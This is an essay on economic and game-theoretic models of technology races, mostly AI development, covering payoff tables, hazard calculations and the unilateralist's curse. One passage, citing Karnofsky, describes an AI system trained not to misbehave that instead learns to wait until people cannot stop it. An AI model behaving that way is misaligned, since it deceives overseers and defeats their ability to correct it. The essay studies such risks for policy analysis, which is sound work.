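# Foreseeing harm in technology races when the racers do not fully understand the technology

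## What a technology race is, and what racers may fail to understand

A technology race is a competition to build a new technology, in which finishing first brings rewards, taking care slows a racer down, and one racer's failure can harm them all. The racers may be states, companies or research teams. The wartime effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany did is one example, and economists now describe the competition between artificial intelligence (AI) companies as another. Racers often do not fully understand what they are building. Researchers disagree about whether the race reduces the racers' understanding, and part of the disagreement depends on what exactly the racers do not know.

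*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) distinguishes technology races from arms races, although the terms overlap. In an ordinary arms race, states build more of the weapons they already know how to make, and the main risks are war and wasted money. In a technology race, the danger comes from developing the technology and first using it. The paper's examples include a Soviet biological weapons laboratory that caused an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, killing more than 100 people by the paper's count.

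*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of a technology race. Each team's score is its skill minus the precautions it takes, the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of zero. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this assumes disaster hits all firms equally. Other models drop that assumption. In *To regulate or not* (2019), disaster strikes only the player who cut corners, so care protects the player who takes it. When disaster hits everyone, a careful firm that loses the race still suffers from the winner's carelessness.

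Because a race takes time, modellers often measure its danger as a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because each later month counts only if all the earlier ones passed safely (0.99^12 is about 0.89). Gan traces an AI laboratory's hazard to two sources. Having a model of a given capability in use carries a risk every month, and training a stronger model, "whose properties nobody yet knows", carries a risk with each step up in capability. A laboratory that pauses avoids the risk of new steps but still faces the risk from the models it already has.

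No racer bears all of the danger it creates. Economists call the part that falls on others an external cost. In Gan's main scenario there are three laboratories, a disaster at any of them ruins all three, and each counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go. Two thirds of what each laboratory puts at risk by hurrying therefore belongs to its rivals. Customers and bystanders would suffer too, but the laboratories do not count those losses. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, likewise assume that firms lose only their future profits in a disaster, and note that firms that cared about wider social losses would find it easier to hold back.

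### A race between two firms

A simple game shows how a race can push firms to be careless. Two firms each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to be careful or careless. A careless firm always beats a careful one and takes a prize of 10. Firms that make the same choice tie and take 5 each. If one or both firms are careless, a disaster happens with probability p and leaves both with nothing. There is no risk of disaster if both are careful. The expected payoffs are as follows.

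| What the firms do | Risk of 20 percent | Risk of 60 percent | Any risk p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5 each | 5 each | 5 each |
| One careless, one careful | 8 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 10 × (1 − p) and 0 |
| Both careless | 4 each | 2 each | 5 × (1 − p) each |

At a risk of 20 percent, a firm expects more from carelessness than from care, whatever its rival does. It expects 8 rather than 5 if the rival is careful, and 4 rather than nothing if the rival is careless. Both firms therefore choose carelessness and expect 4 each, though each could expect 5 if both were careful. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own. Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950) introduced the idea for games with any number of players. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's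 Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tried out this kind of game on two colleagues in 1950.

Both firms here judge the risk correctly and take it anyway, because holding back would leave the prize to the other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports somewhat similar behaviour in a laboratory. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind leaned further towards the unsafe option. Underestimating the risk would not by itself explain this.

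At 60 percent, a careless firm that faces a careful rival now expects only 4, less than the 5 it would get from care, so each firm does best to be careful if the other is. If the rival is careless, though, care still brings nothing and carelessness brings 2. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one with both firms careful and one with both careless, and each firm's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to be careful. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a "trust dilemma" and argues that a race between states to superintelligent AI has this form. The older name is the stag hunt. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two players get 2 each if they cooperate, a player who plays safe gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who tries to cooperate alone gets nothing.

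The switch comes at a risk of 50 percent, where 10 × (1 − p) equals 5. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same kind of switch in a model where two firms decide when to stop developing. When the risk is low relative to the profit from continuing, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival also stops. The paper opens with a remark that fits the second case. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so."

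The 50 percent figure depends on two extreme assumptions in this game. Enmity, which measures how much a racer loses when a rival wins safely, is set at 1, meaning that losing to a safe winner is as bad as a disaster. Decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning, is as high as it can be. If a careless firm instead beats a careful one only three times in four, carelessness towards a careful rival stops being the better choice at a risk of one third. Above one half, care is the better choice whatever the rival does, because a careful firm now has a one-in-four chance of winning safely against a careless one. So both firms race when the risk is low, both hold back when it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. Fudenberg and Koh find these three regions in the much richer game of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms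 can change speed at any moment.

All of this depends on what the firms believe, because none of them knows the true risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a government acts on how bad it thinks a disaster would be, and that this belief determines whether it thinks it is in a race, a game of trust, or a situation where stopping is clearly best.

Existing estimates do not settle how risky a race is. Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent, citing surveys in which the median forecast for human extinction is often near 5 percent. Gan uses 75 percent in his main scenario, a figure from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, and 25 percent as his low case. These numbers refer to different scenarios, and none of them is a measurement. Still, a firm that believed the risk was 15 percent would see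 the race as a different game than a firm that believed it was 75 percent.

### Four things a racer may not know

Racers may know what could go wrong without knowing how likely it is. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere. The team's calculations made this look improbable, but Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Teller and others stayed worried until after the first test.

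Racers may also fail to think of a harm at all. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (2015) treats uncertainty about outcomes, some of them unintended and undesirable, as one of the marks of an emerging technology. Unawareness, or never having thought of an outcome, differs from thinking the outcome unlikely. A firm can raise a low probability when new evidence comes in, but only if it has thought of the outcome and given it a probability.

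Racers may also misjudge a rival's progress. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one (*Newsweek*, 1947, cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues). He had overestimated how close Germany was, which is a different mistake from misjudging how dangerous the weapon was.

Finally, a racer may not know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in AI research in 2013. In their view, organisations knew roughly how much money and staff they had, but had little idea how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

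The formal models treat these four unevenly. The theory is well developed for ignorance about rivals and about oneself, but much less developed for ignorance about the danger. Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's, and Emery-Xu and colleagues do the same for states. But the models assume that every racer knows the rule the danger follows. Armstrong and colleagues assume "a definite probability" of disaster that rises as a team skimps on precautions. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, treats the hazard as a known function of how far the technology has advanced.

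### When ignorance about the danger changes a choice

Modellers can do this because uncertainty about a risk need not change what firms choose. Suppose one pair of firms knows that carelessness carries a 10 percent risk, while another pair knows only that the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 20 percent. If a firm that knows the risk is careless against a careful rival, it expects a payoff of 9. A firm that does not know the risk expects 10 if it is 0 and 8 if it is 20 percent, which also averages to 9. If both firms are careless, each expects 4.5, whether or not they know the risk. Every entry in the table is therefore the same for both pairs, so they make the same choices.

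The payoffs change linearly with the risk, so only the average risk matters. This result requires that the players make a single choice, share the same average estimate of the risk, and seek the highest expected payoff, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as a standard view of rational self-interest. (A firm that dislikes unknown odds for their own sake would choose differently.) Under those conditions, uncertainty about the danger doesn't make anyone more reckless. Ignorance about the danger must affect the race in some other way, and there are four.

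Suppose the firms' estimates differ, and one puts the risk at 20 percent while its rival puts it at 60. The firm with the low estimate is careless whatever the rival does. The rival would be careful if the first firm were too, but if it knows what the first firm believes, it expects that firm to be careless. By the rival's own estimate, it then gets 2 from being careless and 0 from being careful, so it is careless as well. One low estimate is therefore enough to start the race.

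There may also be harms that nobody has thought of, and these never enter the average. If two firms count a 20 percent risk from a failure they know about but overlook an independent 50 percent risk, their true risk is 60 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.5). They make their choices using the 20 percent column of the table, but their real payoffs are in the 60 percent column. Studying the known risk more carefully would not correct this error.

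Learning matters once a race involves more than one choice. Suppose one technology has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each month, and another has a monthly chance of either 0 or 2 percent, with equal probability. At first the two look equally dangerous. Over ten years, however, the chance of disaster is about 70 percent for the first and roughly 45 percent for the second. If the second technology went a decade without a disaster, there would be only about an 8 percent chance that it was the dangerous kind. Racers can use what they learn to change course if they learn it in time and are in a position to act on it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of competition between great powers, examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks.

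The remaining route is an error that all racers share. If both firms believe 20 percent and the truth is 60, both are careless and each can really expect 2, when mutual care would have brought each 5. Because they agree, they have no disagreement to alert them to the error. A shared error in the opposite direction can help them. Firms that believe 60 percent when the truth is 20 may both be careful and get 5 each, which is more than the 4 they would have got with accurate knowledge.

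Writers on dangerous technologies give five accounts of how competition affects whether people foresee harm and avoid it. The first is that rivals see the danger and accept it for the sake of the prize, which fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The second is that competition hides the danger from the competitors. Third, some accident researchers hold that people cannot foresee the harm complex systems will do, with or without a race. Fourth, some writers think that people learn what harm a technology does by building and using it. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, which *To regulate or not* describes as the difficulty of predicting a technology's impact before its development is well advanced. Fifth, others, including Fudenberg and Koh, argue that a danger shared by all rivals can restrain them once they see it.

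## The view that rivals see the danger and accept it

On the first account, racers already know enough to be afraid. They go ahead because a rival would otherwise win, and because most of the danger would remain if only one of them held back. More foresight would do little to stop them unless the rewards changed too.

In the Second World War, people on both sides considered the harm that atomic research might cause, and the Americans tried to estimate its probability. In 1942 Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, heard that an atomic explosion might set off the oceans. His first reaction, quoted in Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, was that living under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind. By one account, he later decided to stop the project if the chance of igniting the earth was above roughly three in a million,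 but the calculations came out slightly lower and the work continued. In Germany the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction would certainly stay under control. Speer got no final answer, and he recalled that Hitler disliked the prospect.

AI companies seem to be in a similar position. The University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) points out that some of their leaders publicly warn of disaster while pushing hard to build the technology. If they mean what they say, they are continuing despite knowing the danger.

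### A race in which everyone knows the odds

The model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how much danger incentives can create when nobody is mistaken about the risk. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions), and its score is c − s. The top scorer's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity.

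The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If capabilities range up to 10, that seldom changes the winner, but if they range up to 0.1, it largely determines who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* interprets μ as the difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

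When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n.

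In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en). When this formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and μ equal to 2, safety is 0.4 and the risk is 60 percent. Halving the enmity raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 20 percent. With two teams instead of five and enmity back at 1, safety reaches 1 and the risk falls to zero.

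Now suppose the same two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2, each learn their own capability. A weak team knows that it will probably lose, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. Suppose each team sets its safety at a fraction k of its capability. A rival with capability y then scores (1 − k)y, so a team that cuts its safety by ε overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − k) more capable than itself. This raises its chance of winning by ε/((1 − k)μ), and for a team of capability x, winning is worth kx. The team also loses ε times its existing chance of winning, x/μ. The gain equals the loss when k/(1 − k) = 1, so k = 1/2. The more capable team still wins. Its capability averages 4/3, its safety averages 2/3, and the risk of disaster is one third. For n teams, Armstrong and colleagues find that safety is s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

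If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. To win, the second team must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at that level, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety equals its lead, up to the same maximum. In the example, the lead is at least 1 in a quarter of races, and the leader then takes full precautions. In the other three quarters, safety averages 4/9. The overall risk is 5/12, or about 42 percent.

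| What each team knows | Safety of the winner | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0 percent | 0.50 |
| Its own capability | Half its capability | 33 percent | 0.33 |
| Everybody's capability | Its lead, up to 1 | 42 percent | 0.29 |

All of this information is about capability. In every row, each team knows exactly how care affects the chance of disaster. A leader that sets its safety at 0.3 knowingly accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster because being more careful could let the second team overtake it. The teams also do worse as they learn more about each other. Ignorance of all capabilities is the safest case throughout the model, but the order of the other two can change, since public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when μ and enmity are both low.

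### Carelessness without calculation

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams work out their best choice exactly. The simulations in *To regulate or not* don't require this, because players copy whoever is doing well. In these simulations, 100 players race in pairs. Some always work safely, some always work unsafely, and others start safely and then repeat their opponent's last move. Unsafe players work faster but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings.

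In a short race, the final prize far outweighs any income along the way. Two safe players share the prize. If unsafe players work 1.5 times as fast, two of them also share it but finish sooner, so without a setback each earns 1.5 times as much per round as a player in a safe pair. A 60 percent risk of a setback reduces this to an expected 0.6 times as much. But an unsafe player who meets a safe one can take the whole prize, and expects to earn 1.2 times as much as it would have by working safely. The safe player gets almost nothing. Unsafe behaviour therefore spreads through the population, even though everyone would earn more if all worked safely.

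At this speed, safety is better for the group once the risk is above 33 percent, but imitation favours safety only above 78 percent. Between those figures, imitation leads the players into a race that harms them. The range widens with more than two teams in each race, and the result also holds when the setback hits all the racers. In long races, by contrast, steady income matters more than the final prize and safe players do better, sometimes to the point that the group would gain from more risk-taking.

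These players have no beliefs about danger. The rewards alone make them careless, which supports the claim that incentives cause carelessness. But this also makes careless behaviour poor evidence that real rivals saw a danger and accepted it, since people who had never thought about the danger could behave the same way.

### The most reckless racer sets the level

Polborn's model adds some ignorance about the danger itself. Disaster strikes everyone if any player pushes the technology past a certain threshold. The players don't know where the threshold is, but they all assign the same probabilities to its possible locations. Each chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology, and looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest for the prize.

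The risk depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. A more careful player gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it does better by loosening its restrictions to match. All the players end up equally reckless, even if most of them care little about the prize. The level at which no one wants to loosen restrictions further depends on the player who values winning most.

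Polborn works through a case in which the prize is worth a tenth of what a player would lose in a disaster. If decisiveness is modest, so that a player with 10 percent more strength beats a single rival about 57 percent of the time, the safest equilibrium for two players has a disaster risk of about 7 percent. If decisiveness is high, so that the same advantage wins about 95 percent of the time, the risk is about 42 percent. With the loss from a disaster set at 1, each player then expects to lose about 0.39. If both had held back almost completely, each would have expected to gain about 0.05.

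In this model, the risk of disaster is highest with two players, provided that no player values the prize more than it fears the disaster. With five players in the same example, the risks fall to about 4 and 32 percent. They fall because a small loosening of restrictions is less likely to beat four rivals than one, while a disaster kills a player however many others die.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed, and the risk of disaster rises. The most dangerous number of rivals therefore depends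 on how the modeller sets up the contest. The models more consistently show that rivalry itself makes developers less careful.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A firm that withdraws would still suffer from a disaster caused by another firm. As Dziuda puts it in the UChicago Harris account, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This could explain why a company would ask for regulation while it races. A rule that binds everyone would slow the race, which the company wants but cannot achieve by slowing down alone.

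*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this reasoning further. If a disaster would be equally bad for the leader and the follower, it cancels out when a racer compares moving first with moving second, leaving only the disadvantage of being second. This is an extreme case because it leaves out any effect of the racer's own haste on the chance of disaster, and in the other models that effect holds racers back. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that an advantage to moving first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

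### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Gan tries to measure how much competition speeds up development. His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each decide what share of their computing power to use for making models more capable. Because knowledge about safety builds up over time, a slower laboratory knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the models it already has.

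In one scenario, racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of disaster. These figures are not estimates, and the 18 months and 75 percent are inputs from the AI Futures Project. A common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint payoff would delay the finish to 69 months and cut the chance of disaster to about 6 percent. That rule is very severe, since it cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power. The best rule that delays the finish by no more than a year leaves the risk at 47 percent.

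Gan separates two reasons why the laboratories go faster than they would under the common rule. First, arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning the commercial prize. In his calibration, a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Second, a laboratory doesn't count the part of the hazard that falls on its rivals.

He compares the two by how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard before a laboratory accepts it. Cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period, is 1.39 at full speed. Under a common rule, the laboratories accept another month if it lowers this total by 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A racing laboratory counts only a third of the reduction, so it would need three times as much, or 0.0075, even with no prize for speed. That prize adds another 0.075, so a racing laboratory accepts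 a month's delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.083, which is 33 times the amount needed under the common rule.

| What drives the laboratories | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and uncounted hazard | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| Contest only | 3.1 percent | 33 percent |
| Uncounted hazard only | 0.33 percent | 12 percent |
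| Neither (common rule) | 0.06 percent | 6 percent |

Removing the contest before laboratories count all the hazard from their own research closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If they already count all of it, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted hazard reinforce each other. A laboratory that counts a third of the hazard gives any private gain from speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the hazard. The contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap when averaged over both orders.

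This split partly results from Gan's assumption about how fast the laboratories would race. He chose the strength of the contest to produce that speed, and attributed to the prize whatever the other forces could not explain. The split also depends on how dangerous the technology is. If racing carries a 25 percent risk of disaster, the contest's average share drops to 44 percent. Below a risk of about 12 percent, the prize is not needed to explain the assumed speed, because impatience and the uncounted hazard are enough to push the laboratories past it.

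Two further results support the view that incentives are the main problem. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the laboratories respond by putting more into capability research too. The risk under racing falls only from 75 to 54 percent, whereas a common rule with the same share for safety lowers it to about 4 percent. If one laboratory alone slows to the pace the common rule sets, its rivals cut the share they devote to research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk is still 57 percent.

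### Racers who do not know the hazard

Real racers know much less than the players in these models, so someone who thinks ignorance is the main problem could object that the models leave it out.

The argument that only the average risk matters answers much of this objection. It holds in the model of Armstrong and colleagues if the teams share an average estimate of how dangerous it is to cut corners. Polborn's model already works this way, since his players know only the probabilities of where the threshold might be. In both models, the players must agree on the odds but don't need to understand the technology.

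In Gan's model, uncertainty about the hazard changes the odds of survival even if the average hazard stays the same, because survival does not fall in a straight line as hazard rises. Suppose his laboratories thought the hazard equally likely to be zero or double his figure. The chance of disaster at full speed would be 47 percent instead of 75, and the case for slowing down would weaken even more. Delay helps only if the hazard is the high one, and disaster at full speed is then about 94 percent likely, so slowing down slightly would seldom prevent it. A small delay would add only a quarter as much to the chance of survival as it does when the hazard is known. The prize that a laboratory risks losing by delaying would also be about twice as likely to survive for someone to enjoy. At the racing speed, these laboratories would therefore want to go faster still. They would be responding correctly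 to what they believed, so the incentive account still holds in this case, but their ignorance would make the race worse.

The argument fails when the estimate of the danger is wrong. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), shows how this could happen. In the same full-speed scenario, the hazard rises from 0.0047 a month, or about half a percent, to 1.20 a month, a rate that would give a 70 percent chance of disaster within a month. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months, and the laboratories have roughly a 70 percent chance of getting through it without a disaster. The second half takes about three months, and their chance of getting through it is about 35 percent. Laboratories that judged the danger by their own experience could enter the worst months believing the risk was low. Gan's laboratories cannot make this mistake, because they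 know from the start how the hazard will change.

Compton's decision also depended on his estimate. He was willing to stop the project if the risk exceeded a certain limit, and he went ahead because the calculated risk was below it. Polborn calls such a precise bound "pure fantasy", because the real doubt was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. They sometimes chose wrongly, and one early hydrogen bomb released two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated because they had overlooked how one ingredient of the fuel would behave. Polborn suggests that a more realistic estimate of the risk of igniting the atmosphere might have been 1 percent. That is more than three thousand times Compton's limit, so by his own rule he would have stopped.

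## The view that competition hides the danger from those who compete

The second account holds that competition keeps estimates of danger like Compton's too low. Rivals would take more care if they saw the danger clearly, but a race lets the most optimistic of them decide, discourages research into what could go wrong, keeps bad news inside each team and rewards confidence. Some of these effects occur only in a race, while others appear whenever several people can act separately, even if nobody is competing.

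Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, gave a military version of this account in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He argues that technological superiority is not the same as security. In his view, complex, opaque new technologies will cause accidents and unintended effects, and he expects the American military to lose control of what it creates more than once. A lead over rivals may deter attacks but not accidents. Rivals also tend to acquire new technology soon after it appears, and they may care less about safety or have less money for it. So Danzig expects the pursuit of superiority to raise the risk of losing control, by an amount nobody can reliably estimate.

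In this account, competition mainly affects what people pay attention to. Armed forces put immense energy into preparing for an enemy's malice and too little into preparing for mistakes, their own or the enemy's. A checklist reproduced by Danzig and in Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018) shows the same tendency. Jason Matheny, then director of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, drew on it before launching new programmes. Its questions include how quickly a rival could turn the technology into a weapon, whether America would regret having developed it if someone stole it, and how foreign intelligence services might misread the programme. These questions are useful, and having rivals prompts people to ask them, but no question on the list directly addresses what could go wrong with the technology in American hands.

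Rivals also make testing harder. Companies can test self-driving cars on public roads, but armed forces cannot rehearse against tactics that an enemy has yet to reveal, so some faults in military AI will appear only in battle. Other parts of Danzig's argument do not depend on competition. He told Breaking Defense that the people who make these mistakes are often quite smart, and that opaque technology limits what anyone can understand. By July 2025, when ChinaTalk interviewed him for *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he also worried that the American security establishment was adapting too slowly to be ready for AI.

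Holden Karnofsky (2022), who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, described a similar problem for AI companies in *Racing through a minefield*. He compared them to racers who all want to stay ahead. One that moves too fast may set off a mine that kills everybody, and one that moves too slowly may let someone less careful take the lead. The danger is hard to see because training an AI system not to misbehave might instead teach it to wait until people can no longer stop it. Making a system safe enough to sell may also take much less work than making it robustly safe. Good sales are therefore weak evidence of robust safety, and a company that stops testing once its product sells may never find the larger danger.

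### The most optimistic actor decides

A group can do harm even if all its members mean well and their estimates are right on average. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers cases where any one of several actors can take a step that affects them all. The actor who most overrates the step then decides for everyone. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

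In their model, each of N actors wants to go ahead with a step only if its value to everyone, V, is positive. The actors don't know V, but each sees V plus its own random error, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the step is harmful, V is negative, and an actor rightly holds back when its error is smaller than −V, which happens with probability F(−V). All N actors hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

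The middle column of the table gives this chance when V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The last column adds a private prize worth 0.5 to any actor who goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues leave out such a prize, and its size here is only an illustration.

| Number of actors | Chance that someone wrongly goes ahead | With a private prize of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
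| 1 | 16 percent | 31 percent |
| 4 | 50 percent | 77 percent |
| 5 | 58 percent | 84 percent |
| 20 | 97 percent | Over 99 percent |

The actors in the middle column are neither selfish nor in a hurry. Their average estimate is about right, but the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 too high, and this error grows with the number of actors. This part of the mechanism therefore requires many actors but no competition. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 and reportedly thought they could do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Austin was not racing any of the many others who could have introduced rabbits but had not.

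Competition adds the prize, which raises the chance of a harmful step with five actors from 58 to 84 percent, although nobody's understanding of the danger has changed. The last column therefore combines the first and second accounts of racing, because the most optimistic actors would have gone ahead anyway and those with middling estimates now go ahead for the prize.

Karnofsky has since argued that optimists set the pace in AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, he says that too many of the people involved don't believe in the risks, or don't mind them, for AI companies to be in a prisoner's dilemma where everyone would like to slow down. He expects that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies. His argument also helps to justify his employer,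 Anthropic. 80,000 Hours points out that he has a large financial stake in the company, where his wife is a co-founder and the president.

If he is right about his competitors, competing may have led them to stop worrying about the danger, or the race may have attracted people who never worried while those who did stayed away. Competition hides the danger only in the first case. Either way, people who think the risk is low make the decisions, and as in the two-firm game, one low estimate can be enough to start a race.

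### Ways out of the curse

Actors who know about the curse can correct for it. A sensible bidder bids below its own estimate, because winning would be a sign that it had guessed too high. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an actor should similarly ask what the step is probably worth if its own estimate is the highest. In a case where true values vary around zero as widely as the errors do, they find that each actor should take the step only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four.

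With that rule, the chance that one of four actors takes a step worth −1 falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent, and they would miss a good step worth +1 only about 6 percent of the time. Voting lowers the risk even more. If five actors followed the majority, the harmful step would go ahead about 3 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent if each acted alone.

Both remedies assume that everyone wants the common good. An actor who does can ignore the cases where somebody else goes ahead, because its own choice then makes no difference. It only has to consider the cases where all the others have held back, and their restraint is evidence that the step is harmful. A racer who gets a prize for going ahead cannot ignore the cases where a rival acts, because the harm will then come anyway and the racer can still gain by joining in. The more it expects its rivals to act, the less reason it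 has to be cautious. A racer who loses a vote has a similar motive to ignore the result.

The actors' errors may also be less independent than the model assumes. If five actors shared exactly the same error, they would behave like one actor, and the chance of a harmful step would return to 16 percent. If half the variance in their errors were shared, it would be about 41 percent. Rivals who read the same research and hire from the same pool of people probably share part of their errors. Sharing errors weakens the curse, but it also makes a mistake harder to notice, because fewer rivals disagree.

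Bostrom and colleagues raise a harder objection to their own argument, which is that a rule against acting alone would seem to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and given up his defence of a sun-centred system. Much of what people now call progress began with someone whom most contemporaries opposed. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some excess boldness did them good. Humanity may also have been lucky. The many gambles on science were to some extent a single large bet, so a long run of good results does not prove that the bet was wise.

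Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions often solve the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if computer screening has flagged possible side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Individual optimism does little damage when others will check the work later. In the 1920s nobody could properly check leaded petrol, so its designer's mistake had disastrous effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme harms, weakly regulated activities and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three categories. His reply therefore offers little reassurance about technology races, where later checks are often missing.

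### Safety research also helps rivals

A laboratory that discovers a danger also protects its rivals if the same disaster would harm them all. It pays for all the research but receives only part of the benefit.

Suppose there are three laboratories, and a study of one possible failure would reduce each laboratory's expected loss by 2, a total benefit of 6. If the study costs 3, no laboratory will pay for it alone, even without a race, because it would spend 3 to gain 2. If an equally useful study costs only 1, a laboratory with no race to win would pay for it. But if that study also takes time during a race, and the lost lead is worth 2 to the laboratory, it does better to skip the study, because it would give up 3 to gain 2.

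| Who pays | Study costing 1 | Study costing 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, with no race | Gains 1 | Loses 1 |
| One laboratory, which falls behind | Loses 1 | Loses 3 |
| All three share the cost and the delay | Each gains 1.67 | Each gains 1 |

Having several beneficiaries is therefore enough to cause a shortage of safety research, and a race makes the shortage worse. A laboratory that pauses loses some of its lead, but its rivals gain what it loses, so the shift is no loss to the group. If all three pause together, the lead does not change and both studies become worthwhile.

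Laboratories also have little reason to seek findings that they could not act on. In the two-firm game, a firm is careless whatever rival it faces when the risk is below 50 percent. Learning that the risk was 40 percent rather than 20 would lower its expected earnings but not change its choice, so it would have no reason to buy the information. A developer without a rival could have responded by slowing down. The incentives in the first account therefore help to cause the ignorance in the second, because people who would lose too much by stopping have less use for knowing whether they should.

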